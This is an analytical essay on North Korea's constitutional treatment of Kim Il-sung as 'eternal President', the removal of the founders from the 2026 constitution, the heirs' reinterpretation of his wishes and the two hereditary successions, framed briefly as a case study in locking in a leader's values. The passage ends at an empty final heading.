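# Kim Il-sung as Eternal President of North Korea, and what the case says about locking in a leader's values

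## How North Korea made a dead man its president, and how the title was removed

Kim Il-sung founded North Korea in 1948 and ruled it until he died in July 1994. In September 1998 the country's parliament abolished the office of president and, in the preamble of the constitution, named him "eternal President of the Republic". By the end of March 2026, under his grandson Kim Jong-un, the parliament had removed every such title from the constitution, along with nearly every mention of Kim Il-sung's name. Because the family held power the whole time, the episode is a useful test of whether a ruler can fix his values in place beyond his own death, a possibility that writers on advanced AI call value lock-in.

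North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), is a one-party state. Kim Il-sung was its first leader, followed by his son Kim Jong-il until 2011 and Kim Jong-il's son Kim Jong-un since then. The official doctrine is Juche, usually translated as self-reliance, which the state credits to Kim Il-sung. The Workers' Party of Korea sets policy and the organs of state carry it out. The parliament, called the Supreme People's Assembly, amends the constitution and in practice approves what the leader wants. In its elections, each of the 687 districts has a single candidate, and voters mark their ballots for or against, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026).

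A constitution in such a state does not restrain the leader. Cha and Han (2026), in *북한 新헌법의 의미* ("The Meaning of North Korea's New Constitution"), a brief for the Asan Institute in Seoul, describe it as partly a statement of aims and partly a document that legalises the existing balance of power. If so, its revisions are worth reading closely because they show who had already won power.

### The office he left vacant

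Before 1972 North Korea had no president. Kim Il-sung governed as premier and head of the party, while an old comrade, Choe Yong-gon, served as nominal head of state. A purge in 1967 removed the last people who could challenge Kim, and he began to look for a state office to match his standing. The constitution of December 1972 created the office of president. According to Cha and Han, the president represented the state, commanded all the armed forces and chaired the National Defence Commission. He also headed a new Central People's Committee, which decided domestic and foreign policy and reduced the cabinet to carrying out its decisions.

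The presidency had lost power, including command of the armed forces, by the time Kim Il-sung's death left it vacant in July 1994. In April 1992 the assembly made the National Defence Commission an independent body in charge of the armed forces and deleted the article on the president's military command. Kim Jong-il, already the chosen heir, was the commission's first vice-chairman and became its chairman in 1993. According to Cha and Han, the son by then held most of the power of the state. The father still represented the country abroad and had largely symbolic control of the Central People's Committee.

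It stayed vacant for four years.

### The heir's proposal

Kim Il-sung died on 8 July 1994. Kim Jong-il spoke to senior officials of the party's Central Committee on 11 and 19 July, and the state's foreign-language press has printed the talks in his *Comrade Kim Il Sung Is the Eternal President of Our Republic* (2022). He told the officials that many members of the party's Political Bureau had suggested he become president. He declined and proposed to keep the title for his father alone, as "the first and eternal President in the history of our country", to abolish the presidential system, and to state in law that nobody else would ever hold the title.

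Besides paying tribute to his father, Kim Jong-il used the talks to plan a change in the structure of the state. He said the Central People's Committee would lose its purpose without a president to direct it. He wanted to merge its functions with those of the assembly's standing committee in a new Presidium, with a chairman and several vice-chairmen, and he asked the assembly to make the change at its next session. He also gave practical reasons for refusing the presidency. He argued that a president gets drawn into legislation and the economy, and might in the long run lose touch with the party and the army, on which the survival of the revolution depended.

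Cha and Han give a less flattering explanation. They say Kim Jong-il had less charisma than his father and little reason to become formal head of state, since the National Defence Commission already exercised most of the real power and the post carried responsibility toward the outside world. The two accounts are compatible, because in both he preferred to hold power without the formal post.

Nothing in the July talks suggests that Kim Il-sung asked for the title or for his body to be preserved. Kim Jong-il cited his father's instructions for the general shape of the leadership system and for his own concentration on the party and the army. He cited none for the title, saying instead "I am resolved" and "I propose." He also announced as his own decision that he would preserve his father's body in the palace Kim Il-sung had named the Kumsusan Assembly Hall and rebuild it as a memorial.

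The evidence suggests that Kim Jong-il wrote the clause, because the published text of his talks doesn't mention a dying wish from his father. He was addressing his father's officials three days after the death, and a dying wish would have been his best argument. The regime published the text and may well have edited it in the decades since to match later events, as the plan in it fairly closely resembles the eventual constitution. But editors would more likely have added a dying wish than removed one.

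### What the 1998 revision changed

The assembly adopted the revision on 5 September 1998. Its preamble, in the translation that the Constitute Project publishes as *Korea (Democratic People's Republic of) 1972 (rev. 1998)*, is almost entirely about Kim Il-sung, whom it calls the founder of the state, "the sun of the nation" and a "genius ideological theoretician". Near the end, it states that the Korean people "will uphold the great leader Comrade Kim Il Sung as the eternal President" and will carry his ideas forward under the party's leadership. The next sentence describes the whole document as "a Kim Il Sung constitution" that gives legal form to his ideas on how to build a state.

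None of this gave the dead man anything to do. The articles that set up the organs of state contain no eternal President. He has no powers there and no term of office, and no official needs his signature. The living divided his old functions among themselves:

- The chairman of the National Defence Commission, Kim Jong-il, commanded all the armed forces. His commission could declare war, order mobilisation and appoint senior officers.
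- The president of the assembly's Presidium represented the state and received foreign ambassadors' credentials. The Presidium as a body ratified treaties, granted pardons and made law between sessions.
- The premier represented the government and ran the cabinet, which took charge of the economy and most administration.

The Central People's Committee was abolished, as Kim Jong-il had proposed. Cha and Han regard the Presidium president's role as nominal and say the real authority lay with the chairman of the National Defence Commission.

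The legal effect of the 1998 revision was therefore to abolish the presidency, which left no post for anyone else to fill. The "eternal" clause was ceremonial. Kim Jong-il had wanted a legal guarantee that no one else would ever receive the title, but the preamble contains no such guarantee, and a later assembly could restore the office by amending the constitution. Disrespect for the founder is dangerous in North Korea because of the party's loyalty rules and the security police, and it would be just as dangerous without the preamble.

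The word "eternal" did not protect the title from amendment either. Article 97 of the 1998 text lets the assembly amend the constitution with the approval of more than two-thirds of all deputies, and it makes no exception for the preamble. Germany's Basic Law, by contrast, bars any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity or the country's division into federal states. No independent court could protect Kim Il-sung's title, since the power to interpret the constitution belonged to the Presidium, which answered to the assembly. Two-thirds is a high bar in a parliament with an opposition, but in this one only the living leader's consent mattered, so from the start the clause could be removed whenever he agreed.

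### From "eternal President" to "eternal leaders"

According to the table in Cha and Han, North Korea revised its constitution eleven times between 1998 and March 2026. It had made eight revisions in the fifty years up to and including 1998. Much of the later revision concerned the living leader's powers. In 2009, for instance, the assembly declared the chairman of the National Defence Commission the country's "supreme leader" and transferred the power of pardon to him from the Presidium.

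In April 2012, four months after Kim Jong-il's death, the assembly added him to the constitution's preamble alongside his father. Kim Il-sung remained eternal President, and Kim Jong-il became eternal Chairman of the National Defence Commission. In June 2016 the assembly replaced that commission with a State Affairs Commission under Kim Jong-un, which would have left Kim Jong-il as eternal chairman of a body that no longer existed. The new preamble removed the word "President" from the clause about Kim Il-sung and gave both men the same title. In the Constitute Project's *Korea (Democratic People's Republic of) 1972 (rev. 2016) Subsequently amended*, the people uphold them together as "the eternal leaders of Juche Korea".

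The constitution called Kim Il-sung "eternal President" for just under 18 years. Kim Jong-il had wanted to reserve that title for his father forever, but within five years of Kim Jong-il's own death, a joint title for both men replaced it. The clause containing the joint title lasted until the latest round of revisions, which brings the total for the two versions to about 27 and a half years.

The *DPRK Constitution (2019)* (2024) still contained the joint clause. It also praised Kim Jong-il for carrying out "the cause of immortalizing a leader for the first time in history", openly crediting the founder's immortality to his heir.

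### The text of 2026

According to Cole (2026) in *North Korea drops new constitution*, the country's constitution had been offline since March 2024. Kim Jong-un had declared the two Koreas separate and hostile states a few months earlier. Financial News's *North Korea scraps references to Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il* (2026) reports that a newly elected assembly amended the constitution unanimously at its first session, on 22 and 23 March 2026. Outsiders learned what the amended version contained on 6 May, when South Korea's Ministry of Unification released a copy. North Korea posted the text on its official web portal, Naenara, only on Tuesday 10 November, according to Reddy (2026) in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*. Cole gives the date as a day later.

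The assembly could have struck the "eternal leaders" in October 2024, January 2025 or March 2026. Financial News attributes the removal of the founders to the March session, and that may be right. But the copy from Seoul was the first to become public since the revision of September 2023, and 38 North's *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (2026) counts all three rounds of amendment in between. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) calls the document "most likely an amalgamation" of changes from several sessions.

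The table compares the old preamble with the new one. The first line of the old column is the 2023 wording as the Institute for the Study of War quotes it, and the other lines come from the 2019 text. The new column follows the translation in Pyongyang Examiner's *Constitution of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (2026)*.

| Subject | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the state is | A Juche state embodying the two Kims' "state-building ideas and achievements" | A "people-centered socialist state" |
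| The founder | "founder of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the father of socialist Korea" | No mention |
| Title of the dead leaders | "eternal leaders of Juche Korea" | None |
| Their mausoleum | "eternal sanctuary of the entire Korean nation" | No mention |
| Name for the constitution | "Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il Constitution" | "the true law code of the people" |
| Guiding ideology | Kimilsungism-Kimjongilism only (in Article 3) | Kimilsungism-Kimjongilism, the "sole guiding principle" (now in the preamble) |
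| Whose ideas the state carries out | Those of the two Kims | Those of "the leader", without a name |
| Final goal | Completing the cause of Juche | The same |

Kim Il-sung's name appears once in the new constitution, down from 21 times in the 2023 version, according to a count by the news site Daily NK cited by the Institute for the Study of War. The remaining mention is in "Kimilsungism-Kimjongilism", the official label for the combined ideas of the first two leaders. (The translated preamble uses the label twice in one sentence, so the count evidently treats both uses as one mention.) Cha and Han, who worked from the ministry's side-by-side comparison in Korean, also found that all other references to both men had been removed from the preamble.

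The 2026 constitution no longer gives anyone an "eternal" title. In the translation in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*, the language of eternity now appears in the description of the national anthem, which celebrates "an everlasting people's state". Cole cites a Korea JoongAng Daily report that the version on Naenara is consistent with the copy from Seoul, so there seems to be no reason to doubt that copy.

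The obligations toward "the leader" are new, although they look like a remnant of the founder's cult. 38 North lists among the additions both the leader's "monolithic leadership system" and the rule that all state affairs follow his ideas and intentions, and Cha and Han find no earlier constitution that stressed the leader's role to this degree. The Korean word is *suryong*, the regime's highest term for a leader. The older preamble placed it before Kim Il-sung's name, but the new one uses it alone. Both analyses take it to mean Kim Jong-un, who has thus taken over the founder's term. He may have dropped the founders because he was confident in his own authority or because he wanted to be free of their commitment to reunification.

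He also took over much of the founder's old office. The new text makes the chairman of the State Affairs Commission "head of state". He receives ambassadors' credentials, a duty that belonged to the Presidium's president in 1998. He can veto the assembly's laws and, while it is in recess, dismiss its chairman and the premier. The assembly can no longer recall him. Pyongyang's official English name for the post is "President of the State Affairs", according to a 38 North footnote, so in English North Korea again has a living president.

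The amendment rule has hardly changed. Article 101 of the new constitution requires approval by two-thirds of all deputies, so the clauses about "the leader" are no harder to delete than the ones they replaced.

The party's charter has changed in a similar way, and it arguably matters more than the constitution, which places all the state's activities under the party's leadership. On 3 September 2026 the Institute for National Security Strategy in Seoul released the charter, the first time the full text had become public. IANS's *North Korea drops unification goal, cements Kim as sole leader* (2026), drawing on the South Korean agency Yonhap, reports that the charter strengthens Kim Jong-un's authority and leaves out the achievements of Kim Il-sung and Kim Jong-il. The exact date of this deletion is also uncertain, because the released text combines a revision that South Korean intelligence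 places in June 2024 with changes the party adopted at its congress in February 2026.

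## Who decided what the dead leader wanted

Kim Il-sung died in July 1994, but his orders still bound everyone in North Korea. In practice, only his successor could decide how they applied to later events, such as the famine of the late 1990s. *The Constitution of North Korea* (Yoon, 2003) describes a system in which party directives override the law and the leader's word overrides everything else. If the successor misstated the founder's wishes, no court could correct him and citizens could not safely try to.

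### The Ten Principles

The Ten Principles, the party's code of absolute loyalty to the leader, made it an offence to disagree. Daily NK, a news site in Seoul with sources inside the North, says that in practice the code outranks the constitution.

The code came out of a policy dispute. In 1966 and 1967 Pak Geumcheol, the fourth-ranking member of the party's Political Committee, and several colleagues questioned Kim Il-sung's heavy defence spending and argued for more consumer goods. They also tried to tone down the cult around him. According to Person, in *The 1967 Purge of the Gapsan Faction*, Kim replied in March 1967 with a speech calling for a "monolithic ideological system", in which members would obey the leader unconditionally. The party purged the critics in May. A Hungarian diplomat complained that the only explanation officials gave was that they could tolerate deviations from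 the party line, but not a lack of respect for Kim Il-sung.

Kim Jong-il turned this demand into a written code in 1974, the year the party endorsed him as heir. He had help from the party ideologist Hwang Jang-yop, who later defected to South Korea. The code had ten articles, divided into 65 clauses. Collins and Mortwedt Oh (2017), in *From Cradle to Grave*, a report for the Committee for Human Rights in North Korea, drew on defectors' testimony to list what the authorities treat as a violation of each article. These five bear most on who may interpret the leader:

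| Article (1974) | Requirement | Examples of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Make Kim Il-sung's authority absolute | Questioning the party's decisions, or disputing the official history of the family |
| 4 | Take his instructions as a creed | Failing to study the code, or questioning its relevance |
| 5 | Obey his instructions unconditionally | Failing to carry out directives from the leader or the party |
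| 6 | Unite the party around him | Proposing alternatives to official policy, or acting against the leader's intent "as interpreted by the Party" |
| 10 | Hand down his achievements from generation to generation and complete them | Complaining about living conditions in comparison with the past or with South Korea |

Twenty years before Kim Il-sung died, Articles 6 and 10 settled who would interpret his wishes. As the authorities apply Article 6, the party's account of his intent is the one that counts. A clause of Article 10 required the whole of society to establish the sole leadership of the "Central Party" in order to complete the Great Leader's work. People understood "Central Party" to mean Kim Jong-il, according to the inquiry that reported to the UN Human Rights Council in 2014, so he had used a code about obeying his father to require obedience to himself.

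The party enforces the Ten Principles in ordinary life. Namgung's *Kim Jong Il's Ten Principles* (2008) describes weekly meetings at which party members confess their faults and criticise one another, using the leader's teachings as the standard. Penalties range from a warning to a re-education camp. Collins and Mortwedt Oh write that breaking the Ten Principles brings harsher punishment than breaking the criminal code, and that most inmates of the political prison camps are there for violating them.

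Kim Jong-un revised the code after Kim Jong-il's death, when he could invoke a dead father as Kim Jong-il had. NK Econ Watch's *DPRK updates "Ten Principles"* (2013), which reprints reports by Yonhap and Daily NK, dates the change to June 2013 and calls it the first in 39 years, although Collins and Mortwedt Oh date it to June 2012. The new version has 60 clauses, does not mention communism, and adds Kim Jong-il's name to Kim Il-sung's. Its prologue refers to the country's nuclear arms. Ishimaru (2014), in *Program for the Legitimization of Kim Jong-un Regime*, published photographs of a pocket edition smuggled out of the country. The title now refers to a monolithic "leadership" system instead of a "thought" system, and Article 3 requires people to defend to the death the authority of both dead leaders and "the Party". Ishimaru takes "the Party" to mean Kim Jong-un. On this reading, the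 term passed to him with the office.

### Rule by dying behest

After Kim Il-sung died in 1994, Kim Jong-il governed by claiming to carry out his father's *yuhun*, as North Koreans call the instructions a dead leader leaves behind. The anthropologist Heonik Kwon describes the practice in *North Korea's New Legacy Politics*, published by E-International Relations. State media announced that Kim Il-sung's "physical life" had ended but his "political life" would last for ever, and the regime made it the nation's duty to preserve that political life. The state declared three years of mourning and suspended many normal party and government activities. Kim Jong-il waited until October 1997 to become general secretary of the party.

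Kim Jong-il's main policy in those years was "military-first politics", which put the army ahead of the party and, where necessary, ahead of the civilian economy. Kwon explains that the regime justified this as a defence of the founder's authority during a crisis, when the Soviet bloc had collapsed and famine was killing a great many of the people whom propaganda called the founder's children. This left critics very little room, because objecting to the army's share of resources meant objecting to the protection of Kim Il-sung's legacy, and the Ten Principles forbade that.

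Kim Jong-un used the same method on his own father. On 31 March 2013 he told the Central Committee to follow Kim Jong-il's legacies "without any divergence and without any compromises". He then introduced a new policy of building the economy and the nuclear arsenal in parallel, credited it to Kim Jong-il, and traced it back to a speech that Kim Il-sung gave in 1962. But Kim Jong-il had put the military first for most of his rule. A week later, an article in the party newspaper implied that the idea had been Kim Jong-il's but that circumstances had kept him from acting on it. If an heir can cite wishes that the dead leader never acted on, he can justify almost any policy.

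Three of Kim Il-sung's commitments are well enough documented to check against what his heirs did.

### Unification

Kim Il-sung wanted from the start to unify Korea under his own government, and he went to war for it in 1950. In 1972 the two Koreas jointly declared that they would seek unification peacefully and without outside forces. Yoon notes that the constitution of that year included a clause on peaceful unification. The commitment lasted, at least on paper, for almost three decades after Kim Il-sung's death. Both of his successors signed joint declarations with South Korean presidents, and Article 9 of the constitution still committed the state to "strive to achieve national reunification" (quoted in Huh, 2026, *North Korea's new constitution deepens split with Seoul*).

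Kim Jong-un abandoned the goal of reunification with his two-state declaration of December 2023. In January 2024 he asked the assembly to amend the constitution accordingly. That month the regime also demolished the Arch of Reunification in Pyongyang, which Kim Jong-il had built to commemorate Kim Il-sung's proposals. In *North Korea drops reunification goal from constitution*, Connor (2026) calls the amended constitution a sharp break. It does not mention unification, and its new Article 2 names the Republic of Korea as a neighbour to the south, alongside China and Russia to the north.

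The constitution's new text is milder than Kim Jong Un's speeches. He had asked for a clause defining the South as the "primary foe", and state media reported in October 2024 that the constitution called it a hostile state. The text released in 2026 has no such wording, though some news reports said it did. Lee Jung-chul of Seoul National University, quoted in The Korea Times' *N. Korea's revised constitution defines territory, drops reunification references*, sees this as groundwork for peaceful coexistence. 38 North's *Paving the Way for Hostile Coexistence?* (2026) is more pessimistic and concludes that Kim keeps the law vague to preserve his freedom of action, while expressing the hostility through speeches and party policy. The report of the February 2026 party congress called the South an "eternal enemy", which supports the more pessimistic view. On either view, North Korea has abandoned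 its founder's goal of reunification.

This is the only open break among the three cases. Kim Jong-un argued that successive South Korean governments had all wanted to absorb the North. He didn't present the change as his grandfather's wish, and doing so would have been hard because Kim Il-sung had said so much in favour of unification.

### Nuclear weapons

Kim Il-sung's record on nuclear weapons is ambiguous. He built the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, but he also approved a joint declaration with the South, in force from February 1992, that barred both sides from possessing nuclear weapons. In June 1994, weeks before he died, he told former American president Jimmy Carter that he was willing to freeze the nuclear programme.

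Kim Il-sung's heirs described denuclearisation as his dying wish while they built nuclear weapons. Kim Jong-il told South Korea's unification minister this in June 2005, sixteen months before the first nuclear test. In April 2012 the assembly wrote the country's nuclear status into the constitution. In June 2013 the National Defence Commission declared that denuclearising the peninsula was the will of both dead leaders. That same month, by NK Econ Watch's dating, Kim Jong-un added a mention of nuclear arms to the prologue of the Ten Principles. He repeated the claim about his predecessors' will to Xi Jinping in Beijing in March 2018.

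The regime reconciled its nuclear weapons with Kim Il-sung's wish by reinterpreting what he had wanted. It said he had wanted the whole peninsula free of nuclear weapons, including an end to the American nuclear threat, so the North could keep its own arsenal until that threat ended. Kim Jong-un has since stopped claiming to obey the wish. In March 2026, according to NPR's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026), he promised to make the country's nuclear status permanent. The German broadcaster DW reports that he again refused to trade disarmament for security guarantees. Article 89 of the new constitution gives him command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate their use, which the Institute for the Study of War interprets as preparation for an attack that kills or isolates him.

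It is hard to say whether any of this betrayed Kim Il-sung. The evidence for his dying wish comes from the men who ignored it, and he may have privately wanted a bomb all along. In that case, his heirs did what he wanted, even though it contradicted his public position.

### From Juche to "people-first"

Juche dates from a December 1955 speech in which Kim Il-sung called for a revolution centred on Korea rather than the needs of its allies. The 1972 constitution made Juche the state's guiding principle. Kim Jong-il kept it and introduced the military-first idea, which the assembly added to the constitution alongside Juche in 2009.

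Kim Jong-un then changed the emphasis again. In January 2013 he told party officials that the essence of Kimilsungism-Kimjongilism was putting the people first, and in January 2021 a new party charter replaced military-first politics with "people-first" politics. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the slogan is now the main theme of state propaganda, which presents his domestic policy as a campaign to raise living standards.

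Both heirs justified these changes by claiming to have found the true meaning of what they had inherited. The slogans have changed more than the priorities. In 38 North's translation, a new Article 61 requires a culture of "giving importance to military affairs" throughout society and the preparation of the whole people for a war of resistance. By the same analysis's count, the share of Kim's public appearances devoted to military matters rose from 27 per cent in the 83 days before the congress of February 2026 to roughly 64 per cent in the 83 days after it.

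The new slogan is also hard to reconcile with Kim Il-sung's record. Pak Geumcheol and his colleagues argued in the 1960s that it was time to improve living standards, and Kim Il-sung purged them. His grandson has presented a similar-sounding promise as the essence of Kim Il-sung's thought.

### The retreat from the founders' cult

Until recently, the heirs changed Kim Il-sung's policies but kept or enlarged his cult. In 1997 Kim Jong-il introduced the Juche calendar, which counts years from his father's birth in 1912. The smuggled edition of the Ten Principles is dated Juche 102, or 2013. State media stopped using the calendar in October 2024, the same month the assembly made its first amendments after Kim Jong-un's two-state speech.

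According to the Institute for the Study of War, Kim Jong-un has also scaled down state celebrations of his father's and grandfather's birthdays. At the party congress in February 2026, he left out both men's names for the first time. The assembly continued this pattern in March, when it deleted the "eternal leaders" in its last round of amendments.

### Why Kim Jong-un removed them

Analysts disagree about Kim Jong Un's motive. The Institute for the Study of War argues that he wanted to free himself from inherited constraints. The constitution's commitment to unification was tied to the two founders, so praising them in the preamble would have contradicted the state's treatment of the South as a foreign enemy.

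Others see a further concentration of power in one man. Han Ki Bum, a former deputy director of South Korea's intelligence service, told Huh that the amendments codify Kim's "one-man dictatorship". The Asan Institute sees the new constitution as extending the leader-centred system that earlier revisions built.

Another motive is to look like a normal state. Jeon (2026) argues in *The Significance of the Renaming of North Korea's Constitutional Title* that the regime dropped the word "socialist" from the constitution's title for this reason and isn't abandoning socialism. In the Washington Examiner's *North Korea drops reunification goal from constitution after 70 years*, Christopher Green of the International Crisis Group points out that normal states name their adversaries in defence white papers, not constitutions. Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification accepts that the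 text may look more conventional, but told Huh that the real purpose is to strengthen Kim's personal power.

These motives can coexist, but they explain different changes. The wish to look normal explains the new title and the missing insults, but hardly accounts for a clause requiring all state affairs to follow the leader's ideas and intentions. One-man rule explains that clause but not the founders' removal, since Kim Jong-un already ruled alone when the preamble named them throughout. The timing favours the constraints explanation, because the Juche calendar and the "eternal leaders" both disappeared after he renounced unification, the one inherited commitment he could not plausibly reinterpret. But this is an inference from the order of events, and Kim had begun promoting his own authority well before 2023.

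### The name and the aims

Kim Il-sung may have lost less than the deletions suggest. The state's only official ideology is still named after him and his son, but this is weak evidence of continuity because Kim Jong-un has already redefined what the ideology means. The leader's absolute authority is stronger evidence, because it has survived every revision. In 1967 Kim Il-sung demanded unconditional acceptance of the leader's orders, and in 2026 his grandson put the leader's "monolithic leadership system" into the constitution. If Kim Il-sung valued absolute rule by one man most, his heirs have preserved it for more than thirty years since his death.

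It is unclear whether Kim valued absolute authority most. Person suggests that he suppressed debate in 1967 so that he could carry out the policies he thought the country needed, above all a strong defence. On that account, he wanted absolute authority at least partly to achieve other aims. One of those was unification, which his heirs have abandoned while keeping the authority. They did most of their reinterpreting of his wishes while the constitution still called him eternal, so his name there was never a reliable sign that the state was pursuing his aims.

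## How power passed from father to son, twice

Kim Il-sung's heirs could reinterpret his wishes only because the family still held power after he died. The family also kept power after Kim Jong-il died. Both times, experts abroad expected the regime to fall.

### Why heirs are dangerous, and sons less so

When a dictator dies, several people may want his job, and no court or election can settle who gets it. Senior officials have to back someone, and those who choose wrong can lose their careers or their lives, so each tries to guess whom the others will support. A successor who looks weak is more likely to be challenged. Goldring and Ward (2023), in *Elite Management Before Autocratic Leader Succession*, give an example from South Korea. After the military ruler Park Chung-hee was assassinated in 1979, his prime minister, a career bureaucrat with no following of his own, became president.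 A general seized power in a coup less than seven weeks after the assassination.

One remedy is to name an heir early, but an heir attracts followers and may not want to wait. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem. According to *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022), it is why most autocrats avoid naming an heir. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to a chosen successor in 2019 but kept much of the real power. During the protests of January 2022, the successor forced Nazarbayev out of his remaining post and arrested his allies. Other members of the elite may also reject the leader's choice. Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him.

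A son eases both difficulties. He is a generation younger than the ruler and can expect to inherit if he waits, which is less true of other relatives. Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea, for example, took power in 1979 by overthrowing his uncle. A son is also the predictable candidate, so officials can rally to him without a fight. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that this is why elites outside the family accept hereditary succession. Kokkonen and Sundell's *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* offers some support. It studied monarchs in 28 states over 800 years and found that successions raised the risk of civil war, but that the risk was lower where the eldest son inherited.

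Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, tested Tullock's idea on dictators who were not monarchs. He examined 258 who had ruled for at least three years since the Second World War and found 22 cases in which hereditary succession was a real possibility. The outcome depended largely on whether the ruler or the ruling party had come first. In seven cases the ruler came first. Five of those rulers groomed sons, and all five sons took office. In the other fifteen cases the party came first, and only three sons succeeded. Brownlee argues that a party that has chosen a leader before can do so again, whereas officials without that experience settle for the son.

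The pattern fits 17 of the 22 cases, which is impressive, but the sample is small. North Korea fits the explanation well because the Workers' Party had never had to replace Kim Il-sung when he began to promote his son.

### Kim Jong-il's twenty years as heir

Kim Jong-il had to compete for the succession, most seriously with his uncle Kim Yong-ju, Kim Il-sung's younger brother. According to 38 North's *Hereditary Succession in North Korea*, the son won the contest and his father's support in the early 1970s, when he was about thirty. He became the designated heir in February 1974, although the regime did not announce it. He also ran the party department that handles appointments, promotions and discipline, which he used to build a network of loyal officials and to learn what was going on inside the party.

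Kim Jong-il was first presented publicly as heir at the party congress of October 1980, where he ranked second in the party's Secretariat, third in its Military Commission and fourth in its Politburo. Only his father had ever ranked so high in all three at once. He became commander of the army in 1991. By the time Kim Il-sung died, Kim Jong-il had been heir for twenty years, so officials had very little doubt about who would take over.

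Inherited power was awkward for a communist state, since other communist governments condemned it as feudal, and so had North Korea until it adopted the practice. But the regime already sorted its citizens by descent, favouring the families of anti-Japanese guerrillas and punishing those of landlords and collaborators, so the founder's son had the best pedigree. *Saving Socialism* (2026), a study of North Korean publications from the period, finds that after the Soviet Union fell, propagandists also presented the dynasty as a safeguard against the collapse that other communist parties had suffered. This justification came after the fact, since the succession was well under way before 1991.

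### Kim Jong-un's three years

Kim Jong-il made no comparable preparations until he had a stroke in August 2008. His eldest son, Kim Jong-nam, had not been a contender since 2001, when Japanese officials caught him at Tokyo's airport with a false passport. The youngest son, Kim Jong-un, was in his twenties at the time of the stroke and held no official title.

The regime now moved quickly. It began a propaganda campaign for Kim Jong-un in the army in December 2008 and made members of the security services swear allegiance to him early in 2009. He was a four-star general by April. Later that year the heads of the main security bodies began reporting to him. Several analysts believe he ordered the sinking of a South Korean warship and the shelling of a South Korean island in 2010, partly to make sure the army would obey him. His father died of a heart attack in December 2011, a little over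 three years after the stroke.

Goldring and Ward used Kim Jong-il's stroke to study how a dictator prepares for a succession. Rulers usually plan a succession when their relations with the elite allow it, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A sudden illness avoids much of that problem. They recorded who accompanied Kim at 1,573 public events between July 1994 and November 2011, from missile tests to visits to shoe factories. They gathered biographies of the 230 elite members who attended and based their main analysis on the 161 who appeared at least twice. Kim had relied mainly on military men before the stroke, so the researchers treated them as his inner circle and party officials as relative outsiders. The table gives the average share of events that each group attended.

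| Main role | Before the stroke | After the stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Party | 2.77% | 7.19% |
| Military | 6.59% | 5.61% |
| Cabinet | 1.48% | 2.77% |

Only the rise for party officials is statistically significant. The rise does not appear if the dividing line is moved to 2004, when Kim Jong-il's hold on power was strongest, or to the first nuclear test in October 2006. Goldring and Ward conclude that he was building a power base for his son from people who owed their new prominence to the succession and had little chance of seizing power themselves.

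Later events mostly support Goldring and Ward. Of the 30 party officials whose attendance rose significantly, 18 held important posts in Kim Jong-un's first two years, compared with 7 of the 41 whose attendance did not. But six of the 30 died in suspicious circumstances, vanished or lost their positions while Kim Jong-il was still alive, which is odd if he meant them to support his son. The data are also limited because they come from state media, and people with secret jobs may rarely appear in public. Nobody outside the family knows what Kim Jong-il intended, and Goldring and Ward accept that they have not shown that his strategy caused the regime to survive.

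Once in office, Kim Jong-un purged the army chief Ri Yong-ho in July 2012 and had his uncle by marriage, Jang Song-thaek, executed in December 2013. Kim Jong-il had sentenced Jang to hard labour in 2004, restored him two years later and promoted him again after the stroke, so Jang was one of the people meant to protect the heir. Goldring and Ward (2025), in *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond*, see these purges as part of a regular sequence in which a new dictator first relies on the supporters his predecessor gave him while he pushes aside the old inner circle, then turns on some of those supporters.

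### What the forecasts of collapse missed

Since the early 1990s, American officials had expected the regime to fall. According to *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (Byman and Lind, 2010), some members of the Clinton administration reportedly agreed in 1994 to support supplying the North with nuclear reactors because they assumed it would collapse before Washington had to deliver them. In 1997 the commander of American forces in Korea said the country would "disintegrate", and a team of government and outside experts predicted that it would collapse within five years. When Kim Jong-il died, Victor Cha, a former director for Asian affairs at the US National Security Council, wrote in the *New York Times* that the regime would not hold together, though he was unsure whether it would fall within weeks or months.

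These forecasters were right about the economy but wrong to assume that a ruined country must have a weak ruler. The famine of the 1990s killed between 600,000 and a million people, by the estimate Goldring and Ward use. Byman and Lind argue that Kim Jong-il depended on a group of between 200 and 5,000 officers, party officials and bureaucrats, and could keep them comfortable while others starved. Residents of Pyongyang sometimes received double the food rations of people in the provinces. The worst hunger was probably in about 35 rural counties that the government closed to the World Food Programme.

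Byman and Lind describe six tools that kept the family in power. The first three work mainly against popular revolt and the others against coups:

- **Social control.** The party runs every organisation, so potential opponents have nowhere to meet and build trust.
- **Ideas and information.** Schools and state media teach the family cult and a fierce nationalism, and radios receive only government stations.
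- **Force.** Informers watch every neighbourhood and workplace. Perhaps 200,000 people were in political prison camps in 2010, and the regime punishes offenders' relatives as well.
- **Buying off the elite.** Loyal officials receive good housing, imported goods and access to foreign currency.
- **Use of foreign governments.** Aid from abroad helps to pay for these rewards.
- **Protection against coups.** The army has a split chain of command, and the units that guard the leader and the capital answer to separate commanders.

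They published their article the year before Kim Jong-il died and judged that a coup or revolution remained unlikely. The regime survived his death, which fit their judgment and contradicted the forecasts of collapse.

The effect of outside support is harder to judge. The regime survived the loss of Soviet aid, so no single patron was indispensable, but it soon found other donors. Byman and Lind estimate that it had extracted more than $6 billion from South Korea, the United States, China and Japan since the late 1990s, when its annual output was about $20 billion. Its neighbours feared that a collapse would bring refugees, stray nuclear weapons and perhaps a war between great powers. The domestic tools might have worked less well without this money, although the regime also earned foreign currency from arms sales and smuggling.

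Nuclear weapons cannot explain the first succession, which came twelve years before the first test. They may have mattered more in the second, in 2011. Byman and Lind stress that the weapons helped the regime at home by winning concessions from abroad and giving a hungry army something to be proud of. Their article deliberately leaves out how dictators protect themselves from foreign overthrow, so it probably understates what the weapons did for the Kims.

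### How unusual North Korea is

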